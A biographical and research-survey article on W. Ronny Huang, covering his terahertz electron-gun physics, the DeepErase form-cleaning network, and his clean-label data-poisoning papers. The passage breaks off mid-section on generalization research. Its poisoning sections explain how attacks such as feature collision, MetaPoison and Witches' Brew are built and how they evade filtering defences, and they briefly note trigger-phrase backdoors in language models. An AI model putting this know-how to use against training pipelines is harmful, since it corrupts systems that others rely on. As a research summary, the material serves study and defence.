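# The career and research of W. Ronny Huang

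## Where did Huang train, and how did he come to machine learning?

W. Ronny Huang is a research scientist who trained in laser physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and moved into machine learning around 2018. In machine learning he is best known for papers on data poisoning, which he wrote with Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland. (Data poisoning means changing part of a training set, the labelled examples from which a model learns, in order to control how the trained model behaves.) He later went to Google to work on speech recognition. The main steps, with the document behind each:

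- 2014: a master's degree from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Huang's thesis, *High field, high efficiency terahertz pulse generation by optical rectification* (2014), is about making strong terahertz pulses from laser light.
- 2016: a miniature electron gun. He was an MIT student at the time but did the work in Hamburg, at the Center for Free-Electron Laser Science (CFEL), according to CFEL's *Scientists shrink electron gun to matchbox size*.
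- 2017: a PhD from the same MIT department, with the thesis *All-optical electron acceleration with ultrafast THz pulses* (2017). Franz Kärtner and Erich Ippen advised him on both degrees.
- From about 2018: the poisoning papers. Goldstein's group page at the University of Maryland has him among its former lab members.
- 2019: Ernst & Young, the accounting and consulting firm, which is his address on Huang, Qi and colleagues' *DeepErase* (2019).
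- By 2021: Google, judging by the publication list on Google Research's *W. Ronny Huang* page.

Huang earned his doctorate at MIT in Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to the MIT thesis record, Google's page, and a 2016 MIT News article, *Toward X-ray movies*. It is easy to assume the degree came from Maryland, because that is his address on the poisoning papers. The Maryland page correctly lists MIT but says the degree was "in Physics", an understandable mistake because the thesis is entirely about physics.

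The Maryland page gives no dates or job title for Huang, although it lists several of his colleagues as postdocs. An online profile aggregator also lists a Cornell degree and time at NASA and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, but these are unconfirmed because none of them appears on his MIT, Maryland or Google pages.

### The terahertz electron gun

An electron gun knocks electrons out of a metal surface and accelerates them from rest into a beam. Researchers who want to watch a material change state or a chemical bond break need that beam in very short bursts. They either fire the bursts straight at a sample and record how the electrons scatter, or feed them into a much longer accelerator and use the fast electrons to make X-ray pulses. Huang told MIT News that bursts this short let you "kind of freeze the motion of electrons inside molecules".

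Electrons repel each other, so a dense bunch spreads out while it is still slow. The gun has to accelerate the bunch quickly, which takes a strong electric field, but too strong a field damages the gun's metal. In *Terahertz-driven, all-optical electron gun*, Huang, Fallahi and colleagues (2016) put the practical limit at around 10 million volts per metre for guns that run on a constant voltage and 200 million for guns that run on radio waves.

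Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and visible light, allow accelerators to be smaller and use stronger fields. A 3-gigahertz radio wave is 10 centimetres long, while a wave at 0.45 terahertz, the frequency Huang's team used, is about two-thirds of a millimetre. The accelerating structure can shrink with the wavelength. Metals also withstand stronger fields at higher frequencies, with the breakdown threshold rising as the square root of the frequency. Infrared light would extend both advantages, but its field reverses too fast for slow electrons to stay synchronized with it.

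Another advantage is that one laser produces both the flash that frees the electrons and the terahertz pulse that accelerates them, so the two are synchronised without a separate system. James Rosenzweig, a physicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not one of the authors, told MIT News that this was one of the design's main attractions.

Good terahertz sources were scarce, and Huang's master's thesis was about building one. The method sends an infrared laser pulse through a crystal of lithium niobate, which converts a little of the light into terahertz radiation. Infrared light travels through the crystal more than twice as fast as terahertz waves do, so the researchers tilt the front of the laser pulse to keep the two in step. *Novel Ultrafast Sources From THz to X-Rays*, from MIT's Ultrafast Optics and X-Rays Group, describes this technique. It is a little unclear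 how well Huang's version worked. In his master's thesis he reported that 3.7% of the laser energy came out as terahertz radiation, but in his doctoral thesis three years later he called 1% a record. The lower figure is safer because it is more recent and matches the roughly 1.0% in the team's first gun experiment.

Huang, Nanni and colleagues (2014) described that experiment in *Toward a terahertz-driven electron gun*. They freed electrons from a flat copper surface with a green laser pulse and hit them with a terahertz pulse whose field peaked at 72 million volts per metre. The electrons gained 18 electronvolts on average and 92 at most. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron picks up in crossing one volt.) That is very little, and the equation for the electron's momentum $p$ helps to explain why:

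$$p = q\int_{t_{\text{emit}}}^{t_{\text{escape}}} E(t)\,dt$$

Here $q$ is the electron's charge, $E(t)$ is the terahertz field, and the integral runs from the moment the electron leaves the metal to the moment it leaves the gun. A terahertz pulse pushes the electron one way and then the other, so the second half of the pulse cancels much of the momentum gained in the first. In the team's simulation, a single electron reached 120 electronvolts and then fell to 26. The kinetic energy is $p^2/2m$, where $m$ is the electron's mass, so doubling the field quadruples the energy, which made a stronger field the obvious next step.

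The 2016 gun strengthened the field of a terahertz pulse by squeezing the pulse between two copper plates, bent so that they stand 6 millimetres apart at the edges and 75 micrometres apart at the centre. The pulse enters at the wide end, and the taper funnels it into the central gap, which is roughly a ninth of its wavelength. Light is normally hard to focus that tightly, but a pair of parallel metal plates can carry a wave through a gap much narrower than its wavelength with almost no distortion. The team calculated that the peak field rose from 153 million volts per metre in open space to 350 million between the plates.

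The electrons come from a copper film, 30 nanometres thick at its thinnest point, that forms part of one plate. An ultraviolet flash strikes the film from behind and frees electrons on the side facing the gap. The terahertz field then drives them across the gap and out through a slit in the opposite plate. The researchers measured the electrons' energy by applying an opposing voltage and recording how many still got through.

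The electrons' energies depended heavily on when the ultraviolet flash arrived. When it came 2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) ahead of the terahertz pulse, the fastest electrons reached 0.8 kiloelectronvolts (keV), but energies within a bunch varied by 20 to 30%. When it came 0.8 picoseconds after the centre of the pulse, the bunches came out near 0.4 keV with a spread of only 5.8%, and each held about 200,000 electrons. The gun fired more than a billion times without getting noticeably worse.

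In the thesis, Huang claims field strengths above those of the best working radio-frequency guns. The 350 million figure was calculated from the pulse's energy and shape, not measured directly. When Huang and colleagues instead worked backwards from the electron energies, they got 480 million. The two estimates are well apart, but both exceed 200 million, so the claim looks sound. The team's 2014 simulations put the electron energy of a future terahertz gun at about 100 keV, which they described as comparable to the guns then in use for ultrafast diffraction, but the device they built reached less than a hundredth of that. It was good enough for low-energy electron diffraction, which uses slow electrons, but was otherwise a proof of principle.

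Google's page credits Huang with "the first handheld laser-driven particle accelerator". The copper device fits in a hand, at 34 by 24.5 by 16.8 millimetres, but the laser that powers it does not. The team used CFEL's large laser laboratory. The device was also not the first accelerator to run on laser light. *Sub-keV Electron Gun Driven by Ultrafast THz Pulses* (2016), a conference summary by Huang, Fallahi and colleagues, cites a 2015 experiment that used a laser and a silicon structure to accelerate electrons already at 96 keV. Huang's own group had also accelerated electrons with terahertz pulses earlier. *Linear Electron Acceleration in THz Waveguides*, by Nanni, Graves and colleagues, with Huang as fourth author, reported a gain of 7 keV over 3 millimetres. That machine accelerated electrons that were already moving, whereas a gun starts them from rest.

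The thesis's narrower wording, "the first ultrafast THz-driven electron gun", is better supported. Even so, the 2014 paper acknowledges two other groups that had used terahertz fields to accelerate electrons from atoms and from a nanometre-scale tip, though with far less charge per bunch.

As for who did what, Huang is first author of ten on the 2016 journal paper and Kärtner, the last author, led the project.

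### From optics to scanned forms

No reason for Huang's change of field appears on his MIT, Maryland or Google pages. The Maryland page mentions his "expertise in optics and imaging" alongside his work in computer vision, so working with images may have led him to machine learning, but that is a guess. His time at Ernst & Young probably overlapped with his Maryland work, since *DeepErase* came out in 2019, between the poisoning papers of 2018 and 2020.

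*DeepErase* describes a neural network that cleans images of scanned forms before software converts them to text. Insurers, law firms and governments use such software, but it makes mistakes when an underline, the edge of a box or a stray pen stroke runs through a word. Huang and Yike Qi, who share equal credit, built the network with two colleagues. The network marks each pixel as stray ink or not, and the program then turns the marked pixels white.

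A network like this needs many examples with every pixel correctly labeled, and labeling by hand is slow. The team spent about three hours on 60 images. They then wrote a program that added lines, boxes, smudges and pen strokes to clean pictures of words, about 280,000 printed and 110,000 handwritten. Because the program added the stray ink itself, it could label those pixels automatically. It left any pixel where stray ink crossed a letter unmarked, so that the network would learn not to erase the text. The team also converted every image to pure black and white, which stopped the network from using shade to distinguish stray ink from text.

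The test was whether ordinary text-recognition software read the cleaned images better. The figures below are the percentage of words it got wrong.

| Images | With stray ink | After DeepErase | Original clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed words, artificial mess | 93.9 | 34.7 | 20.9 |
| Handwritten words, artificial mess | 77.8 | 47.2 | 20.2 |
| Printed words, real tax forms | 78.9 | 64.2 | n/a |
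| Handwritten words, real tax forms | 98.4 | 84.9 | n/a |

The gain is large on artificial mess but shrinks to about 14 percentage points on real US tax forms, where the software still misreads most of the words. Even that result may slightly overstate how well the method works. Huang and colleagues write that they had not seen the tax forms before designing their mess-making program, but some of the lines and boxes they fed into it came from the same collection of forms. *DeepErase* did beat a similar network trained on the 60 hand-marked images, which misread 73.9% of the printed words on the tax forms, but this was a weak comparison because that network had so few examples to learn from.

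### How a network learns from examples

The networks in Huang's poisoning papers are image classifiers, and they learn by much the same steps as *DeepErase*. A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and puts out a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "frog". In between are layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic are the network's weights, and there are often millions of them. Training from scratch means starting with random weights, when the outputs are no better than guesses. Training then repeats a short loop:

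1. Take a small batch of images from the training set, each with its correct label.
2. Run them through the network and read off the probability $P$ that it assigns to each correct label.
3. Compute the loss, a single number for how wrong the network is. A common choice is the average of $-\log P$. At $P = 0.5$ an image adds 0.69 to the sum, and at $P = 0.99$ it adds only 0.01. *DeepErase* uses this kind of loss for every pixel.
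4. Work out the gradient, which is how much the loss $L$ would change if each weight $w$ changed slightly, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$. The step size $\eta$ is a small number that the engineer picks.

After many thousands of steps, the weights settle into values that let the network label most of the training set correctly. Engineers often save time by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on other data and training it further on their own data.

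A large network can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss does not by itself show generalization, which is accuracy on examples the network was not trained on. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images and measure the share that the trained network gets right, called its test accuracy. The *DeepErase* team held back a tenth of their images. The tax forms were a harder test because the team's own program had not generated them. Test accuracy is an average over many images, so a network can score very well and still get one particular image wrong every time.

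## What did his data-poisoning research show?

In papers from 2018 to 2020, Huang and his co-authors showed that an attacker can sometimes control how a trained network labels a particular image by making small changes to a small part of its training set. The first attacks needed favourable conditions. Later ones worked on networks trained from scratch, though how often they succeed depends heavily on how they are tested.

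The papers are about clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has the label a human would give it. A poisoned picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is labelled "frog". The attacker therefore needs no access to the labelling, and could put altered pictures online and wait for someone to collect them. The attacker picks one target image in advance and tries to make the trained network misclassify it. The target image is not altered and is not in the training set.

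This differs from adversarial examples and backdoor attacks, which both require the attacker to control the input at the time of use. An adversarial example is an input that the attacker alters slightly to fool a normally trained network. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training set, such as a small patch on some images, and later adds the same trigger to any image they want the network to get wrong. An attacker may not have that control over the input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can get its own into the filter's training set by sending them to people at the organisation that runs the filter. However, a poisoning attack of this kind works only on the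 target chosen beforehand, while a backdoor trigger works on any image that carries it.

### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs*, on which Ali Shafahi and Huang are equal first authors, introduced an attack called feature collision. It relies on feature space, the numerical representation of an input in a network's last layers, where similar inputs lie close together. Two pictures can look completely different to a person and still sit side by side in feature space. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture $b$ (a frog, say) and looks for a poison $p$ that solves

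$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

Here $t$ is the target image (say, an airplane) and $f$ gives an image's position in feature space. The first term pulls the poison towards the airplane in feature space, the second keeps it looking like the frog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When the network trains on the poison with its correct label, "frog", it has to shift the boundary between the classes so that the poison falls on the frog side. The airplane is right next to the poison in feature space, so it usually ends up on the frog side too.

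Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network that told dogs from fish, with its feature extractor frozen so that only the last layer could be retrained. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target image and a single poison, and it succeeded every time. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The network's test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

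The perfect score depended heavily on the experimental setup. The last layer had 2,048 weights but was trained on only 1,801 examples: 900 dogs, 900 fish and the poison. A layer with more weights than examples can fit every example exactly, even one in a very unusual position, so it was bound to fit the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that 100% is not generally possible. The attacker also knew the frozen layers exactly.

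Retraining all the layers made the attack much harder. The team tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A single poison failed because the network adjusted its earlier layers until the poison frog was back among the other frogs in feature space, while the target airplane stayed among the airplanes. The researchers then used many poisons and blended a faint copy of the target image into each one as a watermark, which made poison and target harder to separate. About 50 watermarked poisons got a bird classified as a dog about 60% of the time. With airplanes as targets, the success rate was 53% for random ones and 70% for those the network had classified with the least confidence before the attack. In these tests, the network was fine-tuned from weights it had already learned on the same images, rather than trained from scratch.

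Feature collision has another weakness. Every network has its own feature space, so a poison that sits on top of the target in one network may be some distance away in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) describes an attack that instead surrounds the target with several poisons. Chen Zhu led the project and shares equal credit with Huang. If the last layer puts all the poisons in one class, it must put anything between them in that class too, so the target no longer has to be in one exact spot. The team altered five ship images, 1% of a fine-tuning set of 500. When only the last layer was retrained, the attack made most of the networks they tried classify a frog as a ship about half the time or more, while feature collision never succeeded more than half the time. When all layers were open to retraining, the new attack almost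 always failed until the team surrounded the target in several layers at once. That raised success above 60% on the kinds of network they had used to make the poisons, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design.

### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

Both of these attacks need a feature space that already exists when the attacker makes the poisons, and training from scratch provides none. Poisoning is also a bigger practical concern when training from scratch, because people often scrape the large datasets it uses from the web, while fine-tuning sets tend to be small and carefully chosen.

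Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, presented the first clean-label attack to work in this setting. Huang and Jonas Geiping, then at the University of Siegen, are equal first authors, and the others are Liam Fowl, Gavin Taylor of the US Naval Academy, and Goldstein. They dropped the idea of collisions and went back to what the attacker actually wants, which they wrote as two optimization problems, one nested inside the other:

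$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta\big)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's normal training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that give the lowest loss on the clean images $X_c$ and the poisons $X_p$, all with their correct labels $Y$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poisons that make a model with those weights give the target image $x_t$ the wrong label $y_{\text{adv}}$.

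Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network. To learn how a changed pixel affects the final result, the attacker would have to trace its influence through the whole training run, around 100,000 steps, and repeat the process after every adjustment. Huang and colleagues instead worked out how a small change to the poisons would affect the target's label just two training steps later, made the change, and repeated this 60 times.

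Somewhat surprisingly, two steps are enough, for two reasons. First, the first few steps already carry most of the information about how to change the poisons, while numerical errors build up with every further step. Second, a perfect solution for one training run would not be much use, because the attacker does not know the victim's random starting weights or the order in which the victim's network will see the images, and poisons that fit one run too closely fail on others.

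This is why the team used 24 networks, each at a different stage of training, and restarted each one with new random weights when it finished training. Averaging over the networks favoured poisons that push the weights in the desired direction at any stage of almost any run. Each push is small, but a real training run has many of them.

The attack did much better than feature collision. In the fine-tuning setup from *Poison Frogs*, it reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images (0.05%) and needed no watermark. On networks trained from scratch, poisoning 1% of the images (500) gave success rates of 40 to 90%, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. Feature collision had a 0% success rate there, regardless of the number of poisons. The new attack's poisons also worked fairly well on types of network other than the one used to make them, and they still worked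 after the random cropping and flipping that engineers often apply to training images. Test accuracy hardly changed until 10% of the images were poisoned.

Huang and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on a customer's images without revealing how. When they poisoned 0.5% of the training images, the trained models gave the target image the attacker's label more than 15% of the time. The exact rate is uncertain because they trained only 20 models, but the result shows that the attack can work on a system whose design the attacker does not know. None of the researchers had any connection with the AutoML team at the time.

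Since the outer problem can express any goal, the method can do things that feature collision cannot. In one test, the researchers altered images from the target's own class to make the model misclassify the target, as someone might do by submitting altered photos of themselves to a face recognition system. This worked 95 to 100% of the time, although the budget was large, at 10%.

The main drawback of *MetaPoison* was the computing time it needed. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU). In *Witches' Brew* (2020), on which Huang is third of seven authors, after equal first authors Geiping and Fowl, the team estimated that doing the same for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos, would take more than 500 GPU-days. Their own attack took less than four GPU-hours. It picks poisons whose gradient points in the same direction as the gradient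 that would teach the network the wrong label for the target, so ordinary training on the poisons also teaches the wrong label. The attack fooled a standard ImageNet network trained from scratch 80% of the time when 0.05% of the training images were poisoned. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for *MetaPoison*. On Google's AutoML, which the team tested with a single target, the wrong label ranked first in one of five runs.

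### Filtering out the poisons

Huang was also one of three equal first authors on *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a defence against feature collision. A poison frog that collides with an airplane has mostly airplanes around it in feature space. The defence therefore discards any training image whose label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the clean neighbours always outnumber the poisoned ones. The defender does not know the number of poisons, but a $k$ between one and two times the number of images per class worked well.

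The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Against the attack that surrounds the target, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons.

These results are excellent, but only for attacks that place poisons close to the target. Peri and colleagues warn that the defence may do worse when poisons do not cluster this way, as with *MetaPoison*. When Huang and colleagues plotted its poisons in feature space, the poisons neither overlapped the target nor lay among the images of the target's class. The team suggested that filters based on neighbours might therefore be less effective, but did not run the filter to check. Geiping and colleagues tested filtering against *Witches' Brew* and found it little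 better than guessing, because the poisons were spread out in feature space much like clean images.

The filter can fail even against clustered poisons if there are enough of them. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), by Hojjat Aghakhani and colleagues, describes another attack that surrounds the target. It reports that the poisons mostly got past the filter when they outnumbered the training images in the target's own class.

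Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, was the only defence that partly worked against *Witches' Brew*. But getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20%.

### Later tests of the attacks

Goldstein's group, without Huang, later re-tested several of these attacks under common conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced feature collision in a setup close to the original and got 92% success. They then changed one thing at a time. Success dropped to 51% with ordinary training choices, such as randomly cropping and flipping the training images, and to 7% when they mirrored the target image left to right. This is a serious problem for any attack on a physical object, since no two photos of an object are exactly alike. Some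 of the "clean" poisons were also visibly distorted, and the cat in one altered image was unrecognizable.

The team then built a benchmark with random targets and a strict limit on how much each pixel could change. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. *MetaPoison* was not part of the benchmark.

| Attack | Last layer retrained, network known to attacker | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
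|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Surrounding the target (Zhu and colleagues) | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26 |

The two early attacks look more like demonstrations of a weakness than practical threats. *Witches' Brew* is a more practical threat, since an attack that works a quarter of the time on an unseen training run is still worrying. *MetaPoison* probably falls somewhere in between, though this is extrapolated from its direct comparison with *Witches' Brew*.

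Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the usual measure of an attacker's effort, the percentage of training data poisoned. With that percentage fixed at 1%, success still varied with the size of the training set, so percentages from different datasets are hard to compare.

Researchers have since found the same issue in language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. These were backdoor attacks, and the poisoned documents contained obvious gibberish, so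 the result does not carry over directly to clean-label attacks without a trigger. It does suggest that poisoning a tiny percentage of a huge training set can still be harmful.

### Views on data and security

Shafahi and colleagues end their paper by hoping it will draw attention to "data reliability and provenance", meaning where training data comes from and who could have changed it. *MetaPoison*, citing the security researcher Elie Bursztein, recommends that no single source supply a large share of a training set, or even of one class, because this limits how much poisoned data any one malicious contributor can add. This seems sensible, but it offers limited protection against attacks that need only 0.05% of the data, or against an attacker who can pose as many sources.

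They also explain that targeted attacks are harder to catch than attacks that make a model worse in general, because the model behaves normally on everything except the target, and the victim does not know what the target is. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the model alone for security-critical decisions, and suggest additional checks such as interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a network bases its output on. They expected the large amount of computation their attack required to give researchers time to prepare defences, but *Witches' Brew* eliminated most of that computation within the same year.

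The same techniques have benign uses. A copyright holder could subtly alter their images before publishing them, so that any model trained on them mislabels one secret target. Testing a suspect model on that target would then indicate whether its developer had used the images. People could also alter their own photos to protect their privacy.

All of these statements come from teams of authors. Searches turned up no interviews, posts or talks in which Huang alone discusses AI safety, risk or governance. His Google Research profile describes his focus as "robust and generalizable algorithms for speech and language data", so there is little basis for attributing a wider position on AI risk to him.

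## What did he help to find out about how neural networks learn?

Alongside the poisoning work, Huang co-wrote four papers between 2018 and 2021 on why neural networks learn as well as they do, and where they fail. He led one of them, which argues that training finds weights that work on new data mainly because such weights take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. Later tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

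### The puzzle of generalization

Many different settings of a large network's weights fit the training set perfectly, but some of them fail badly on new examples. Training nearly always ends at a setting that generalizes, even though the ones that fail have equally low training loss.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and five colleagues (2019) tried to make generalization less mysterious with pictures and experiments rather than proofs. Huang was the first author, and the paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020.

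The team trained two models on CIFAR-10: a neural network with about 270,000 weights and a linear model of similar size, which adds up weighted pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the network got 92% of the test images right and the linear model 49%. The training method doesn't seem to explain this gap. The team trained another network with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients, and every version generalized far better than the linear model. They concluded that much of the difference must come from the shape of the loss.

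### Flat and sharp minima

The loss can be pictured as a landscape where each point is one setting of all the weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill until it reaches a minimum. At a flat minimum, changing the weights a little in any direction barely raises the loss. At a sharp one, a small change makes the network misclassify many training examples.

Flatness plausibly helps because changing the weights moves the boundaries between classes. If the training examples stay on the right side when the boundaries shift slightly, they must lie some distance from the boundaries, so a new example that resembles a training example will probably be on the right side too.

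To test this, the team needed minima that generalize badly, which normal training rarely produces. They made them by changing the loss:

$$L(\theta) = (1-\beta)\,\underset{\text{training set}}{\text{average}}\big[-\log p_\theta\big] \;+\; \beta\,\underset{\text{extra set}}{\text{average}}\big[-\log(1-p_\theta)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to an example's correct label. The first term is the usual loss, and the second rewards wrong answers on a set of extra examples. A big enough network can minimize both terms. The team used this method, which they called poisoning, to make bad networks for study, not to attack networks as in *Poison Frogs* or *MetaPoison*.

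On a toy problem with two classes of points in a spiral pattern, the team started the altered training from many stages of a normal training run and found a bad minimum nearby each time. Networks at these minima fitted the training points almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. The normally trained network scored 98.5%. In the bad networks, many training points sat in small "islands" of the correct class, surrounded by the other class.

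The same thing happened with photographs of house numbers. Two networks with the same design and starting weights both got every training image right, but one scored 97.1% on test images and the other 28.2%. The network that scored 28.2% had reached a much sharper minimum.

### The argument from volume

This still leaves the question of why training ends up in the flat minima. In the plots, the basins around good minima were wider than those around bad ones, but not dramatically. However, the chance of landing in a basin by random search depends on its volume, and a network's landscape has one dimension for every weight. In an example that isn't from the paper, a basin 10% wider than another in each of 1,000 dimensions has $1.1^{1000}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$, times the volume.

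Huang and colleagues measured this for real networks. They defined a basin as the region around a minimum where the loss stays below 0.1, moved outwards from the minimum in 3,000 random directions, and recorded the distance $r$ to the edge in each. The volume is then

$$V = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}[r^n]$$

where $n$ is the number of weights, $\omega_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over directions. For the house numbers, the good basins were larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude, that is, a factor of 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. This is less strange than it sounds. If the network had about 270,000 weights, like the one for CIFAR-10, a 9% difference in width would be enough.

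The team also used the idea to predict a failure. They arranged red and blue points in rings that a simple circle could separate, then narrowed the gap until any such circle had to pass very close to the points. That solution is sharp, and the networks did not find it but instead drew irregular boundaries around individual red points. This is good evidence for a toy example, because the explanation could easily have failed the test.

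### Objections and later tests

An older objection is that flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in a common type of network, the weights can be rescaled to make a minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the network's outputs. For example, doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the predictions the same, but a further change of a given size to the weights now has a different effect.

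Huang and colleagues replied by rescaling each group of weights to a standard size before plotting the landscape, a method from earlier work in Goldstein's group. This deals with the objection fairly well for their plots, which compare networks of the same design. They list as an open question what "volume" should mean when the weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output.

A more practical problem is that the volume estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude, as Scherlis and Belrose (2025) show in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. In so many dimensions, a few very long directions contribute almost all of the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. The figure of 10,000 orders of magnitude therefore shouldn't be taken literally. The finding that badly generalizing networks occupy a smaller volume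 seems more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose built a better estimator that favours flat directions, applied it to a network with 3.4 million weights, and still found a smaller volume for the version that generalized badly.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the comparison on two more sets of images and also mostly found smaller basins for the bad networks. They then added correctly labelled examples instead of incorrectly labelled ones. Networks trained on more correct data also sat in smaller, sharper basins, as measured on the original small training set, but they generalized much better. On handwritten digits, one type of network scored 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on 60,000, even though the network trained on 60,000 had the sharper minimum when measured on those 60 images.

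This is a problem for the link between flatness and generalization. It also weakens the original comparison, since the bad basins may have been small partly because those networks had to fit extra examples, whatever their labels. However, Fan and colleagues found that wrong labels shrink a basin more than the same number of correct ones. Their results also support the other half of the argument in image classification, where training on the small set consistently ended in the larger basins. This did not always hold for their other tasks.

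A more direct test is to remove gradients. In "guess and check", researchers draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits the training set. If volume explains generalization, these networks should do about as well as normally trained ones. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that they did. Geiping, Goldblum and Goldstein were co-authors, but Huang was not. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reported worse results from guessing than from normal training, and attributed the earlier finding to details of the setup. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples in two classes, because the number of guesses needed soon becomes impractical. A random rule fits 32 such examples about once in four billion tries.

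Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) got further in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* by using a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy, without relying on random guesses to find them. They used small networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The table gives test accuracy in percent for their basic network. "Random" means a typical setting among all those that fit the training set.

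| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, normal training | Clothing, random | Clothing, normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 56.3 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 75.7 |

The advantage of normal training is large with 30 images and much smaller with 300 or 600. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this explains why the studies conflict, since the unfavourable one used very little data and a favourable one from 2026 used much more. This seems plausible, but normal training still had an advantage at 600 images, and for clothing that advantage was slightly larger than at 300.

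The design of the network matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved for a simplified mathematical model that guessing becomes useless as the layers get wider and perfect as the number of layers grows. Volume probably explains a good deal of why networks generalize, especially with plenty of data, but gradient-based training also contributes.

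### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also uses geometry in many dimensions. Huang is second of five authors on the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2019. At the time, researchers kept proposing defences against adversarial examples and others kept breaking them, so the team asked whether a perfect defence could exist.

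Their answer is that for some problems it can't. They treat an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, which the classifier divides into regions, one per class. In many dimensions, nearly all the points in a region lie close to its edge, whatever its shape. For any class that takes up at most half of the cube, a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

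$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

The number $U_c$ measures how tightly the images of the class cluster together. If they are spread evenly over the cube, $U_c$ is 1, and changing an image by a distance of 1 is enough to fool the classifier for more than 99.9% of them. That distance is small compared with the distance between opposite corners of the cube, which is about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

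Evenly spread images would be pure noise, though. Real images cluster, which can make $U_c$ so large that the formula guarantees nothing, and nobody knows the value of $U_c$ for real photographs. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the similar criticism that the argument fails if natural images lie far from the edges of their regions.

The theory predicted that the complexity of the images affects how easily a classifier can be fooled more than the number of pixels does. The team enlarged handwritten digits to roughly the size of CIFAR-10 images and found the digit classifier much harder to fool than the CIFAR-10 one, even when they had trained both on adversarial examples as a defence. They called the question in their title "ill-posed" because the limits on robustness depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how small changes are measured.

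### Making networks easier to train

The remaining two papers are about how quickly and reliably training works. Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, on which Huang is fourth of five authors, starts from the fact that a step that lowers the loss on one example can raise it on another. This happens when the two gradients point in opposing directions. The team called it gradient confusion and said that it is at most $\eta$ if, for every pair of examples $i$ and $j$,

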